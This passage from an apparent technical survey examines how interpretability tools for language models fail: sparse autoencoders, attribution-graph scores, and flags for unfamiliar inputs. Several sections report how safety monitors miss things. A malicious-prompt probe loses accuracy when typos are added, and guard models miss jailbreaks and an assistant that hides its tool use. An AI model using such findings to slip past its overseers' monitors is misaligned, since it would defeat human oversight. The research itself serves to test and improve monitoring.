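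Memory alone probably does not explain this. Luo and colleagues give examples of slow latents with coefficients of 0.70 and 0.77, and even at 0.77 only about 0.5% of the state remains after 20 tokens. Over hundreds of tokens, such latents must have become active again, so the language model's own activations still carried the signal. Luo and colleagues name both the decaying state and renewed activity as likely sources.

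Their comparison on Gemma-2-2B shows what each method costs. The label score measures how well automatic labels predict when a latent is active, and for Temporal Feature Analysis it covers only the novel code:

| Method | Variance explained | Label score | Non-zero entries read by the decoder | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK SAE | 73% | 0.87 | 20 | 76 million |
| Temporal SAE (Bhalla and colleagues) | 70% | 0.85 | 20 | 76 million |
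| Temporal Feature Analysis | 62% | 0.78 | 3,678 | 1,112 million |
| Persistent SAE | 73% | 0.85 | 560 | 76 million |

The result for Temporal Feature Analysis is much worse than the one Lubana and colleagues report. Luo and colleagues trained it on half as many tokens, which may explain part of the gap. Most of the Persistent SAE's 560 entries are small remainders, and it still explains 69% of the variance with only the 20 largest. Its slow latents are harder to label than its fast ones, with a score of 0.79 compared with 0.89.

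### Encoding whole passages

All three methods still reconstruct one token at a time. In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) question whether smoothness between neighbouring tokens is the right goal, because latents for broad concepts often become active at scattered positions. They instead average the activations over a whole conversation turn and train an SAE on the averages.

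In one example, a chatbot wrongly answers that 95 is the highest number below 100 without the digit 9. The averaged SAE's top latents included one for incorrect answers to such puzzles. An ordinary SAE's top latents covered digits and arithmetic but not the error. The researchers hand-picked this example to illustrate the difference.

*Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides a broader test, using SAEs trained on averages over chunks of 32 to 512 tokens. The researchers looked for latents that detect backtracking, where a model abandons one line of reasoning and tries another. After they removed cue words such as "wait", the SAE trained to reconstruct chunk averages still found 66% of the cases, while a BatchTopK SAE and a Temporal SAE each found under 5%. The Temporal SAE's latents still depended on particular words, even though its training encourages similar codes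 on adjacent tokens.

Averaging discards information about which token mattered and puts a new limit on which inputs the SAE can reconstruct well. Der and colleagues measured reconstruction error as a share of the activations' average squared length. Their ordinary SAE had an error of 0.16 on single tokens and 0.36 on averages. The averaged SAE had an error of 0.10 on averages but 1.80 on single tokens, which is worse than returning all zeros. Unlike support switching, these failures show up in the reconstruction error.

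## Attribution graphs: a tool that measures what it leaves out

Reconstruction error has an advantage over most warning signs because anyone can compute it on any input without labels, by comparing the reconstruction with the network's own values. An attribution graph, which is a diagram of how a language model got from one prompt to one output token, shows this error as separate nodes. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic developed the version described here in *Circuit Tracing* (2025) and applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku and a small research model with 18 layers.

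### Replacing the MLP layers

An SAE rewrites an activation, while a transcoder imitates a computation. It reads the input of an MLP layer and predicts the layer's output as a sum of a few dictionary entries. In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), each latent reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the predicted output of that layer and all later ones:

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(W_enc(ℓ) x(ℓ))

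ŷ(ℓ) = W_dec(1→ℓ) a(1) + … + W_dec(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ)

x(ℓ) is the residual stream at layer ℓ, a(ℓ) holds the latents computed from it, and ŷ(ℓ) is the predicted MLP output. Training minimises the squared difference between ŷ(ℓ) and the true output y(ℓ), summed over all layers, plus a penalty on active latents.

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) shortens the explanation because its latents can write to several layers. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer produced a seven-step path made up only of Copenhagen latents. The CLT merged them into latents at layer 1. In one comparison of graphs for the same prompt, the average path from prompt to output had 3.7 steps with per-layer transcoders and 2.3 with a CLT.

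A researcher could run the model with every MLP layer replaced by the CLT's predictions. With the largest CLT for the 18-layer model, which had 10 million latents, this full replacement chose the same next token as the original in about 50% of cases. The test used only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. Errors compound because a mistake at one layer gives the next layer an input unlike those in the CLT's training data.

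### Freezing attention and adding the errors back

Attribution graphs therefore describe a local replacement model, which researchers build for one prompt. They run the original model on the prompt and record three things:

- the attention patterns
- the denominators that the model uses to rescale its activations
- the error y(ℓ) − ŷ(ℓ) at every layer and token

They then hold all three constant. If an MLP layer outputs (3, 1) and the CLT predicts (2.5, 1.2), they add the difference, (0.5, −0.2), to the prediction as a fixed vector.

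With these corrections, the local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original. As *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes, this holds only for the given input, because the errors are specific to it. The match is not evidence that the CLT is accurate, because a CLT that predicted zero everywhere would also match, with the errors supplying every MLP output.

Freezing both attention and rescaling makes the remaining connections linear. One latent's effect on another is the first latent's activation multiplied by a fixed weight, and a latent's input is the sum of the effects on it. The graph has nodes for the prompt's tokens, the active latents, the errors and the likely output tokens. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so an explanation that reaches an error node stops there.

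### The replacement score and the completeness score

Both scores measure how much of the graph depends on error nodes. To compute them, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and scale each node's incoming edges so that they sum to 1. If A is the matrix of these scaled edges, the influence of each node on each other node over paths of every length is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

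The scores are then:

- **Replacement score.** The share of influence on the output that starts at the prompt's tokens and not at error nodes. It equals the tokens' total influence divided by the total influence of tokens and error nodes.
- **Completeness score.** The share of a node's incoming edges that come from tokens or latents and not from error nodes, averaged over all nodes with inputs. Nodes with more influence on the output count for more.

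Suppose a graph has a single path, from a token to latent A, then to latent B, then to the output. Error nodes supply the rest of each node's input. If their share is 20% at every step, the token's influence on the output is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51, which is the replacement score. The completeness score is 0.80, because 80% of every node's input is accounted for. The table compares this with two graphs in which only latent A receives input from an error node:

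| Error share at A | Error share at B | Error share at the output | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 20% | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| 60% | 0% | 0% | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.67 | 0.00 |

In the last graph, nothing leads back to the prompt, but two of the three steps are fully explained, so completeness is still 0.67. An error near the start of a path reduces the replacement score much more than the completeness score.

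### Values on ordinary prompts

For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model should complete with "telephone", the CLT's graph had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. Per-layer transcoders scored 0.78 and 0.37. Their longer paths could explain most of the difference in replacement scores. If the error share were equal at every step, a path of n steps with completeness c would have a replacement score of cⁿ. The average path lengths, 2.3 for the CLT and 3.7 for per-layer transcoders, would then give 0.60 and 0.40. Those lengths come from a different prompt, so the agreement may be partly luck.

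*CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) reports replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95 for CLTs on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. For GPT-2 on the prompt 'The opposite of "large" is', the replacement score was 0.77.

Scores from different set-ups are hard to compare. Full graphs can have millions of edges, so researchers usually prune them, and the pruned nodes then count as errors. For one acronym prompt, Ameisen and colleagues report a completeness score of 0.87 with 236 nodes, 0.70 with 55 and 0.58 with 27. Neuronpedia also has versions of both scores that give credit only to latents the user has grouped, according to *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025).

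A pruning threshold can also be mistaken for a score. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) keeps the latents that account for 80% of the effect on the output. That figure is a setting chosen in advance and doesn't measure how well the transcoder fits a prompt.

### What a high score leaves open

A low replacement score means that much of the influence on the output cannot be traced to its source. A high score means that little influence enters through error nodes, but the explanation may still be useless. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) points out that a graph built from all of a model's own MLP neurons has a replacement score of 1.0. Such a graph omits nothing but doesn't simplify the model, so the score is informative only alongside the number of active nodes.

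Taking absolute values can also hide an important error. Suppose an output receives +6 from one latent, −5 from another and +1 from an error node. The error node supplies half of the net input of 2, but only 1/12 (8%) of the sum of absolute values, so the output looks 92% explained.

The replacement score also doesn't measure how well a full replacement would imitate the model. In a joint report by five AI organisations, Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and their co-authors describe training GPT-2 transcoders further to match the model's output. This brought the replacement's output closer to the model's, reducing the KL divergence from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score also fell, from 0.723 to 0.705.

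### What neither score covers

Ameisen and colleagues discuss seven limitations of their method, and the scores measure only one, reconstruction error. Two others are practical: the graphs are complex, and connections that hold across all prompts are hard to interpret. The remaining four can make a graph misleading even when both scores are high.

The first omission is why the model attends to one token rather than another. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph connects the earlier "Sally" to the output, but it doesn't show that the model attended to that word because "Aunt" came before it. In a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to a latent that is active after "(B)", but leaves out how the model identified 1945 as correct. Freezing attention removes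 this step without creating an error node, so neither score falls. Ameisen and colleagues found many cases in which this made their graphs "essentially useless". Their follow-up experiments also keep attention fixed, so they can't reveal the missing step.

Graphs also omit inactive latents, even when their inactivity matters. In Haiku, latents for familiar names suppress "can't answer" latents. When the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, the "can't answer" latents are inactive, so they don't appear in the graph. The researchers identified them by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin". A correctly inactive latent produces no reconstruction error, so the scores don't reflect its omission.

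Neither score depends on the latents' labels, so swapping the labels of two latents would leave both scores unchanged. Ameisen and colleagues checked their labels for addition by plotting each latent's activity over all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They found that they had made numerous mistakes when labelling from text examples alone. For instance, one latent responds to adding a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9, but they had labelled it as responding to any sum ending in 5. Labels can also be too general. No latent was active on all of a set of twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", so "say 'during'" would be too broad a label for any latent active on those prompts.

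Finally, a CLT can predict the right MLP outputs by a different route from the model's. Suppose layer 1 of a model writes "Texas" when it reads "Dallas", and layer 2 writes "Austin" when it reads "Texas". A single CLT latent active on "Dallas" could write "Texas" at layer 1 and "Austin" at layer 2. Both predictions would be perfect and both scores could be 1, but the graph would show a direct step from "Dallas" to "Austin". The sparsity penalty favours this shortcut because it needs one active latent instead of two. On a prompt about Houston, the latent would be inactive, and if no other latent supplied "Austin", an error node would appear at layer 2. The shortcut would therefore show up in the scores only on the new prompt.

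*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this kind of rewriting in a toy network with a known mechanism. The cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) replaced deep circuits with sums of shallow ones, which common sparsity penalties encouraged. Preliminary evidence from real language models shows that CLTs and per-layer transcoders sometimes imply very different circuits for the same behaviour.

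To test for such differences, researchers change latents in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph. Ameisen and colleagues removed latents one at a time on 20 prompts. The graph's predicted influence had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the actual effect on later latents. They also made the same changes in both the original model and the local replacement model. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers.

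Some of these tests are easy to pass. With attention frozen, the experiment will almost certainly confirm a direct edge between two latents, because it measures the same linear connection that defines the edge. Only the effects further along the path provide real evidence. The two kinds of evaluation can also give conflicting results. Larger dictionaries had better replacement and completeness scores, but their responses to changes matched the original model's slightly less well.

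### A changed fact in Gemma-2-2B

In *Circuit-Diff*, Friedman and Song (2026) measured what happens to the scores when a transcoder no longer fits the model. They edited layers 3 to 10 of Gemma-2-2B with MEMIT, which changes a fact by rewriting MLP weights. One edit changed the Eiffel Tower's location from Paris to Rome. They then built graphs for the edited model using a 426,000-latent CLT that earlier researchers had trained on the original model.

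In 20 trials with one edited fact each, the median replacement score fell by about 0.3 on prompts about that fact, including paraphrases. The completeness score fell by only about 0.06. Neither score changed much on prompts about subjects whose facts were not edited. In the Eiffel Tower example, the edited model answered "Rome" as intended, and the replacement score was 0.49.

This experiment shows which score responds when the CLT's predictions stop matching the MLP outputs. It doesn't measure how far the scores fall on unusual prompts, because it changed the model and not the input. An unusual prompt can cause the same mismatch by producing activations that were not in the CLT's training data. In both cases, the difference appears in the graph as error nodes.

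The edit is also a clear example of conditional shift. MEMIT doesn't change the layers before layer 3, so the first edited MLP receives the same activation as before the edit, but the correct output for that activation has changed. The error node records the change because the tool computes the true MLP output every time. A probe has no true label to compare against on a new input, because nobody supplies one.

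The small drop in completeness fits the worked example, in which an early error cuts off the path to the prompt while most later steps remain explained. More edits produced the same pattern. With ten facts edited instead of one, the replacement score fell from 0.47 to 0.36, but completeness fell only from 0.85 to 0.82. A user who monitored only completeness would probably have missed the problem.

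An average over ordinary text would also have missed the failure. Friedman and Song tried to repair the CLT by training it further on the edited model's activations for Wikipedia articles. They planned to stop once the CLT did as well on held-out articles as it had with the original model. In all 20 trials it met this condition at the first check, after 100 steps, but the replacement score on the edited facts barely recovered. Because the training was so short, this is weak evidence that a CLT cannot be repaired, but it shows that a single edit has little effect on the CLT's average performance.

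A low score also does not mean the rest of the graph is wrong. The latents that appeared after the Eiffel Tower edit included ones for ancient Rome and the papacy. Across 24 edits, Friedman and Song took the top 5% of the latents that appeared after each edit and activated them together in the unedited model. This raised the new answer's score by 9.98, compared with 5.90 for the same number of latents chosen by their influence in the graph.

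There is no universal threshold for a bad score. The edited Eiffel Tower prompt scored 0.49, which is higher than the 0.37 that per-layer transcoders got on the ordinary "telephone" prompt. To interpret a score, a user needs to compare it with scores for ordinary prompts from the same model, transcoder and pruning settings.

### Long, garbled and multilingual prompts

Few published measurements of these scores cover the prompts most likely to break a transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues report averages over 260 short passages of ordinary training text. Their main example of an unusual prompt is a malware request written with scrambled capitals and letters, which Haiku refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had triggered the refusal. The failure was visible in this case, but one example doesn't show how reliably the scores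 would detect others. Lindsey and colleagues report that many graphs have too many error nodes for researchers to trace the important circuits, but they don't say which kinds of prompt are worst.

Long prompts are often missing from the data. *CodeCircuit* (2026), which uses attribution graphs to judge whether generated code is correct, skips prompts over 550 characters. Lindsey and colleagues list graphs for thousands or hundreds of thousands of tokens as an open problem. Der and colleagues compute versions of both scores, but their graphs are built from SAEs for whole conversation turns, so the scores do not show how length affects a token-level CLT.

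Ameisen and colleagues provide graphs for a few French prompts, such as "Fait: Michael Jordan joue au", but these are too few to show whether scores differ systematically between languages. That comparison would require only the same facts in several languages and a graph for each prompt, with no labels.

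## Can the user be warned on a given input?

Probes have no counterpart to a transcoder's error nodes, so a warning about a probe's reading must come from another source, such as the activation, an SAE's encoding of the activation, the probe's own score or the scores of other probes. Researchers have mostly tested these warnings on ordinary classifiers rather than interpretability tools, so much of the evidence is indirect.

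### Distance from the training activations

The usual measure is the Mahalanobis distance, whose square for an activation h is

D² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

where μ is the average training activation. Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each number varies and how strongly each pair of numbers varies together. Suppose an activation has two numbers, each with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are equally far from the average in the ordinary sense. But D² is only 4.2 for (2, 2), where the numbers rise together as usual, and 80 for (2, −2).

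The measure needs no labels, but it assumes that the training activations form a roughly elliptical cloud. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) lists this assumption among the measure's limitations, along with sensitivity to errors in Σ. If the training activations formed a ring, as those for the days of the week do in Llama, the centre of the ring would have a distance of zero even though no training activation lies there.

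Averaging over tokens can also hide an unfamiliar text, as *AP-OOD* (2026) shows with a toy example. If half the tokens in every familiar text have the value +1 and half have −1, the average is 0, the same as for an unfamiliar text whose tokens are all 0. The choice of layer matters too. *TrustMix* (2026) reports that in deeper networks, averaging the distance over several intermediate layers gives a better signal than using only the last one.

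Some failures involve only a small change in the activations. *Latent Undertow* tested a probe that detects malicious prompts from the activation at the end of the user's message. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the probe caught 97.4% of malicious prompts. Adding about three ordinary typing errors per message reduced this to 85.4%.

At the mistyped word, a typo rotated the activation by 43 to 56 degrees but left its length about the same, so a check on length alone would miss it. At the end of the message, where the probe reads, single mild errors moved the activation by only 3 to 8 degrees, compared with an average of 35 degrees between two different prompts. A flag based on distance could easily miss such a small change, unless it was in a direction in which activations rarely vary. The researchers largely repaired the failure without a flag by adding a short fixed text after the message and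 reading the activation there, which reduced the loss from 12 percentage points to 0.6.

### Reconstruction error

*Beyond Interpretability* (2025) uses an SAE's reconstruction error to decide when to steer an image model with SAE latents. It computes the fraction of variance unexplained, which compares the SAE's error with the error from always returning the average activation. If the fraction is too high, it does not steer the model. This is sensible because changing a latent is unlikely to have the intended effect if the latents describe the activation badly.

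A low reconstruction error is much weaker evidence that the latents are right. Mittag and colleagues warn that autoencoders can sometimes reconstruct unfamiliar inputs well. An SAE's latents can take values outside the range they had in training. If two latents have the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) and never exceeded 2 in training, the SAE may reconstruct (50, 50) perfectly by giving both latents the value 50.

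The error can also be zero when the latents are wrong, as in the earlier example where an SAE described "A and C" as a weak "B and C". It does not reveal support switching either. Zhang and colleagues note that training an SAE to reconstruct activations does not guarantee how its latents behave outside the training data. They add that a latent that does not activate on unfamiliar inputs is not necessarily reliable, because it may also miss many familiar examples of its concept.

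### The energy score

Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, combine reconstruction error with the latents that are active. They expect an unfamiliar activation to need more latents than usual, to leave a larger error, or both. Their energy score is

F(x) = ‖x − Dz‖² / s + Σᵢ zᵢ log[(1 − pᵢ) / pᵢ]

Here x is the activation, z its code and D the decoder. The constant s is the median reconstruction error on the training data, and pᵢ is the share of training examples on which latent i is active. The logarithm is 6.9 for a latent active on one example in 1,000, 2.2 for one in ten and 0 for one in two.

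Suppose the error is 1.5 times the median, a one-in-1,000 latent has the value 2, and a one-in-ten latent has the value 1. The energy is 1.5 + 13.8 + 2.2 = 17.5. If both were one-in-ten latents, the energy would be 8.1. The score adds the error to the latents' strengths weighted by rarity, so one strong, rare latent can outweigh many weak, common ones. Suresh and colleagues are therefore inaccurate when they describe the score as combining the error with the number of active latents.

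To test the idea, the researchers needed inputs that were certainly unfamiliar to the model, and such inputs are hard to find when a model is trained on the internet. They therefore trained a GPT-2 model with 25 million parameters on TinyStories, simple stories written by GPT-4 that should contain no typos. The model read one character at a time, so a typo could not change how a word was split into tokens. They trained the SAEs on the same stories.

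The researchers then put one typo in each of a chosen share of the words by swapping neighbouring letters, replacing a letter with one from a nearby key, or changing capitals. The number of different latents active in a story rose almost in proportion to the share of misspelled words. When every word had a typo, the number was nearly 30% higher than on clean text.

The average energy rose from 528 on clean stories to 569 when half the words had typos. It was 558 on modern poetry and 600 on Shakespeare, so the score also responds to style. The table gives the AUC for telling clean stories from misspelled ones. Entropy here is a measure of uncertainty:

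| Flag | 20% of words misspelled | 80% of words misspelled |
|---|---|---|
| Energy score | 0.815 | 0.999 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.762 | 0.982 |
| Entropy | 0.573 | 0.784 |

When 80% of words were misspelled, a threshold two standard deviations above the average energy of clean text correctly classified 97.7% of clean stories and 99.8% of misspelled ones. When 20% were misspelled, the clean story had the higher energy in almost one in five pairs of a clean and a misspelled story. The best threshold depends on the kind and severity of the shift, which a user does not know when an input is unexpected.

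The score does not rely on any latent's label, and three SAEs trained from different random starts gave nearly identical distributions of energy. Flags computed at different layers also mostly agreed, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.87 to 0.98. That agreement was measured on an easy case, text with 80% of its words misspelled, so it does not show that the layers would agree on subtler shifts.

In Llama 3.1 8B, the signal was weaker. Typos in 5% of the words in a multiple-choice exam lowered the model's accuracy from 66.7% to 51.0%, and more typos activated more latents. But on a version of the exam designed to exclude questions from training data, misspelling 75% of the words raised the number of active latents by only about 10%.

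Suresh and colleagues also compared successful and unsuccessful jailbreaks among 9,938 prompts. Of the 100 latents most strongly correlated with success, an average of 10.2 were active in successful jailbreaks and 5.3 in unsuccessful ones, a difference that partly reflects how they chose the latents. A detector based on the number of extra latents classified about 68% of the prompts correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

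The latents were more useful for repairing the model. Training it to make the codes of successful jailbreaks resemble those of unsuccessful ones reduced the jailbreak success rate on new prompts from 46% to 7%.

### What TopK SAEs can still signal

The number of active latents can serve as a warning only if it can vary, and a TopK SAE normally uses k latents per token whether the text is clean or garbled. Suresh and colleagues therefore excluded TopK and BatchTopK designs and used only SAEs trained with a penalty on the sum of the latents' values. In a TopK SAE, a warning would have to come from the reconstruction error or from which latents are active and how strongly.

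Researchers working on image models have tried the latter. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026) train TopK SAEs on several layers of an image classifier. For each new image, they measure the cosine similarity between its SAE code and the average code of the class that the classifier predicts, average the similarity over the layers, and flag the image if the result is low.

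In a vision transformer, this gave an average AUC of 0.924 across collections of unfamiliar images, compared with 0.894 for the best competing method. In an older type of network, its average was only slightly higher, at 0.896 compared with 0.893. The AUC also varied widely between collections. It was 0.986 on handwritten digits, which look nothing like the photographs used in training, but 0.726 on a collection of objects similar to those in the photographs. A threshold that left 95% of ordinary images unflagged also left 84% of the images in that collection unflagged.

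*Sparsity as a Key* (Oh, Shin and Kim, 2026) helps explain why such images are difficult. In the study, unfamiliar pictures classified as plant pots activated many of the latents typical of plant pots, though more weakly and more evenly than pictures of real plant pots did. Someone reading the latents would therefore see a plausible description of the wrong object.

Their flag first rescales the activations of the class's main latents to sum to 1, giving a profile P for the image and Q for the class. The score is the KL divergence

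Σᵢ Pᵢ log(Pᵢ / Qᵢ)

Suppose Q is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). An image with the flatter profile (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) scores 0.17, but an image that activates all three latents at half the usual strength has the same profile as the class and scores 0. Cosine similarity also ignores overall strength, so both flags miss part of the difference that Oh and colleagues observed. Both also need a fixed list of classes, which most uses of language models don't have.

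A flag built from an SAE may work for reasons other than the concepts the SAE learned. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested SAE-based flags on predictions made from satellite data. They ranked errors in predicted tree height better than flags based on the original embeddings did, but they did not rank errors in predicted elevation better. For tree height, an untrained random sparse code improved the ranking as much as the SAE did on one set of embeddings and about a third as much on another.

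### The tool's own score and the Gemini cascade

A probe's score is the cheapest flag, because the user already has it. Kramár and colleagues use it in a cascade, which passes cases with middling scores from a probe to a language model. With two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂, and a probe score s, the cascade returns

- harmless, if s ≤ τ₁
- the language model's verdict, if τ₁ < s < τ₂
- harmful, if s ≥ τ₂

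The error measure is a weighted average that counts false alarms on ordinary requests most heavily. The selected probe had an error of 2.64%, and the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash had an error of 2.04%. Passing about 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower error than either alone, at a small fraction of the cost of running Flash on everything. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the improvement in accuracy is uncertain. Passing more prompts to Flash than the optimum raised the error again, because Flash also makes mistakes, including on prompts that the probe classifies correctly.

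The cascade cannot correct an error that the probe makes with an extreme score. In the earlier example with harmful requests and the phrase "How to", suppose the thresholds are 0.1 and 0.9. A probe with equal weights on harm and phrasing gives 0.5 to a harmful request with other wording, so the cascade passes it to the language model. A probe that relies only on phrasing gives the same request 0.018, and the cascade returns "harmless" without using the language model.

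Long inputs cause a different problem, because averaging can leave harmful and harmless texts with nearly the same score. In the mean-pooling example, a long text containing an attack scored −0.99 and a harmless one −1. To send only the first to the language model, the lower threshold would have to lie between these values, which is hardly practical when the scores of real texts vary by far more than 0.01. A middle band chosen on short prompts also reflects the probe's uncertainty only on short prompts.

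*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), a paper on monitoring automated risk decisions, notes that estimates based on confidence get worse when users need them most. A developer could also send a random sample of extreme scores to the language model. This would help estimate how often confident verdicts are wrong, but it would catch only the errors in the sample.

### Disagreement among fitted copies

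Another approach is to fit several copies of a tool on different samples of the data, or from different random starts, and raise a flag when they disagree. For M probes with outputs p₁ to p_M and average p̄, a common measure is the variance:

disagreement = (1/M) Σₘ (pₘ − p̄)²

In the "How to" example, three of the probes scored the differently worded harmful request at 0.982, 0.5 and 0.018. The variance of these scores is 0.155, which is a clear warning. However, with the usual penalty on squared weights, every copy of the probe reaches nearly the same solution, so their scores agree even in the version of the example where that solution gives the harmful request a wrong score of 0.12.

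Copies of a probe also receive the same activation, so information missing from it cannot make their outputs differ. *Nothing to Disagree About* (2026) demonstrates this for groups of models that use features from a fixed network to predict how a scene will change. When a change in the scene does not affect the models' input, it does not affect their predictions either. Even for unfamiliar actions, which the models did receive as input, disagreement between the models rose by a factor of only 1.2, while prediction error rose by a factor of 2.6.

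Using several copies of a detector helps more with random variation than with unfamiliar inputs. *SIFT* (Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues, 2026) studied detectors that judge whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. More than 80% of the instability in the detectors' verdicts came from random seeds rather than changes in the data, and combining four copies removed much of it. But all the detectors still performed worse on new kinds of data, which averaging over seeds does not address.

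### A test on failures missing from training

Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) provide the closest direct comparison of these flags in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*. They trained guard models, which are language models that classify conversations as safe or unsafe, on a deliberately restricted dataset. They then tested the guard models on seven kinds of unsafe conversation missing from that dataset, including jailbreaks, insecure code and an assistant that hides its use of tools.

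The researchers tried several flags. One was the Mahalanobis distance of the guard model's last-layer activation from its activations on safe training conversations. Another was perplexity, which measures how improbable the text is to a language model trained on safe conversations. They added each flag's score to the guard's score, giving the flag the largest weight that did not reduce detection of familiar unsafe conversations. They also trained five guards and used the highest of the five scores.

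The table shows the share of unsafe conversations each monitor detected when it raised false alarms on 1% of familiar safe ones. The base model is Gemma 2 9B. The last column gives false alarms on safe conversations translated into Swahili.

| Monitor | Familiar unsafe | Jailbreaks | Hidden tool use | Average of seven new kinds | False alarms, Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guard alone | 90.8% | 46.3% | 2.8% | 31.3% | 0.0% |
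| Five guards | 90.3% | 48.4% | 0.2% | 29.5% | 0.0% |
| Guard and perplexity | 91.1% | 61.1% | 0.1% | 36.3% | 10.9% |
| Guard and distance | 91.3% | 64.7% | 8.5% | 38.1% | 98.4% |
| Guard and both flags | 91.1% | 70.0% | 2.2% | 39.2% | 97.8% |

The paper's published averages are higher, at 38.8% for the guard alone and 45.7% with both flags, because they include the familiar unsafe conversations. The flags help by either measure, but the best monitor still misses about 60% of the new failures.

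Taking the highest score from five guards did no better than using one guard, because their outputs were highly correlated. Outputs this similar would also have shown little disagreement, had that been measured instead. Perplexity worked badly when only a few tokens were unusual, because averaging over the conversation dilutes their effect, as in a mean-pooled probe.

Distance helped less with sycophantic or controlling replies. In a larger model, the activations for these replies lay mostly along the same line as those for familiar safe and unsafe conversations, so distance was a weaker sign that the replies were of a new kind.

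The Swahili result shows that treating everything unfamiliar as suspicious causes false alarms on harmless inputs. Adding just 20 safe Swahili conversations to the data for the distance flag reduced its false alarms on Swahili from 98.4% to 7.6%, without lowering average detection of unsafe conversations. To use this fix, a developer must first know which harmless inputs are causing false alarms.

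### When the activation looks ordinary

All the flags for a probe described so far are functions of the activation h: its distance, the SAE's code and error for it, the probe's score, and the variation among other probes' scores. Let g(h) be such a flag, which raises an alarm above a threshold t. If a new context changes what the activations stand for but not how often each occurs, then

P_new[g(h) > t] = P_old[g(h) > t]

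The flag raises alarms exactly as often in the new context as in the old one, no matter how many of the probe's answers are now wrong. The main limitation of these flags is that they can detect covariate shift but not a purely conditional shift.

The two-number probe from the start makes this concrete. Its weights are (2, 0), and its training points are spread evenly over a disc of radius 2. Each number then has a variance of 1, so the Mahalanobis distance equals the ordinary distance from the origin. Suppose an SAE has one latent for each direction along the two axes, and two refitted probes have weights (2, 0.1) and (2, −0.1):

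| Activation | Probe's output | Distance | SAE error | Refitted probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), familiar context | 0.88 | 1 | 0 | 0.88 and 0.88 |
| (1, 50) | 0.88 | 50 | 0 | 0.999 and 0.047 |
| (10, 50) | above 0.999 | 51 | 0 | both above 0.999 |
| (1, 0), label reversed | 0.88 | 1 | 0 | 0.88 and 0.88 |

Distance identifies both remote points, but disagreement between the two refitted probes identifies only one, because both return a score close to 1 at (10, 50). The SAE reconstructs every input, so reconstruction error identifies neither. None of these three flags distinguishes the last row of the table from the first.

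Monitoring tools for ordinary classifiers can miss failures in the same way. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) weakened the link between one input feature and the outcome in 20 steps, without changing the distribution of the inputs. The classifier's precision fell substantially, but two standard tests of the inputs never raised an alarm. The simulation was designed to produce this result, so it does not show how common the problem is.

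In OOD-RL-Bench, where a computer-controlled craft has to land, the detectors easily identified corrupted observations but had trouble detecting late observations or changes in how the craft responded to commands. A delayed observation is still a real one, so it can look normal on its own.

A change of meaning often comes with a change in the activations, so a flag may detect it indirectly. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* makes a similar point about changes in how often each outcome occurs, which its flag can detect only through the inputs that accompany them. But a tool can also remain accurate when the activations are unfamiliar. Tsatsos's probes still worked after further training had rotated the relevant direction, so an alarm about that rotation would mostly have been false.

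The argument also applies only to the activation the flag reads. When a conversation changes what a direction means, the cause lies in earlier tokens, and a flag that reads those tokens might detect the change. There appears to be no published test of these flags on the reversals that Lampinen and colleagues found in conversations about chakras and consciousness. Stacey and colleagues, whose ProbeDrift results point to a conditional shift, compared probes but did not test flags of this kind.

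A simple design for such a test would be to fit the distance and energy flags on the neutral prompts used to train the probe, then compute them for each question after the chakras conversation. The flags might well be high, because the conversation is long and strange. But a flag that detected only the strange conversation would also reject the general science questions in it, where the probe's direction did not reverse. To be useful, the flags would have to be higher for the questions about chakras, where the direction did reverse, than for the general science questions.

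### Abstention and conformal prediction

Once a user has a flag, the simplest response is to abstain, which means giving no answer on inputs with a high value. Conformal prediction is a way to choose the threshold with a statistical guarantee. Its common "split" version works as follows for a probe with two labels:

1. Set aside labelled examples that the probe was not fitted on, say 99.
2. For each, compute a nonconformity score, such as 1 minus the probability the probe gave to the true label.
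3. For a 90% guarantee, take the 90th smallest of the 99 scores. Suppose it is 0.6.
4. For a new input, keep every label whose nonconformity score is at most 0.6, which means a probability of at least 0.4.

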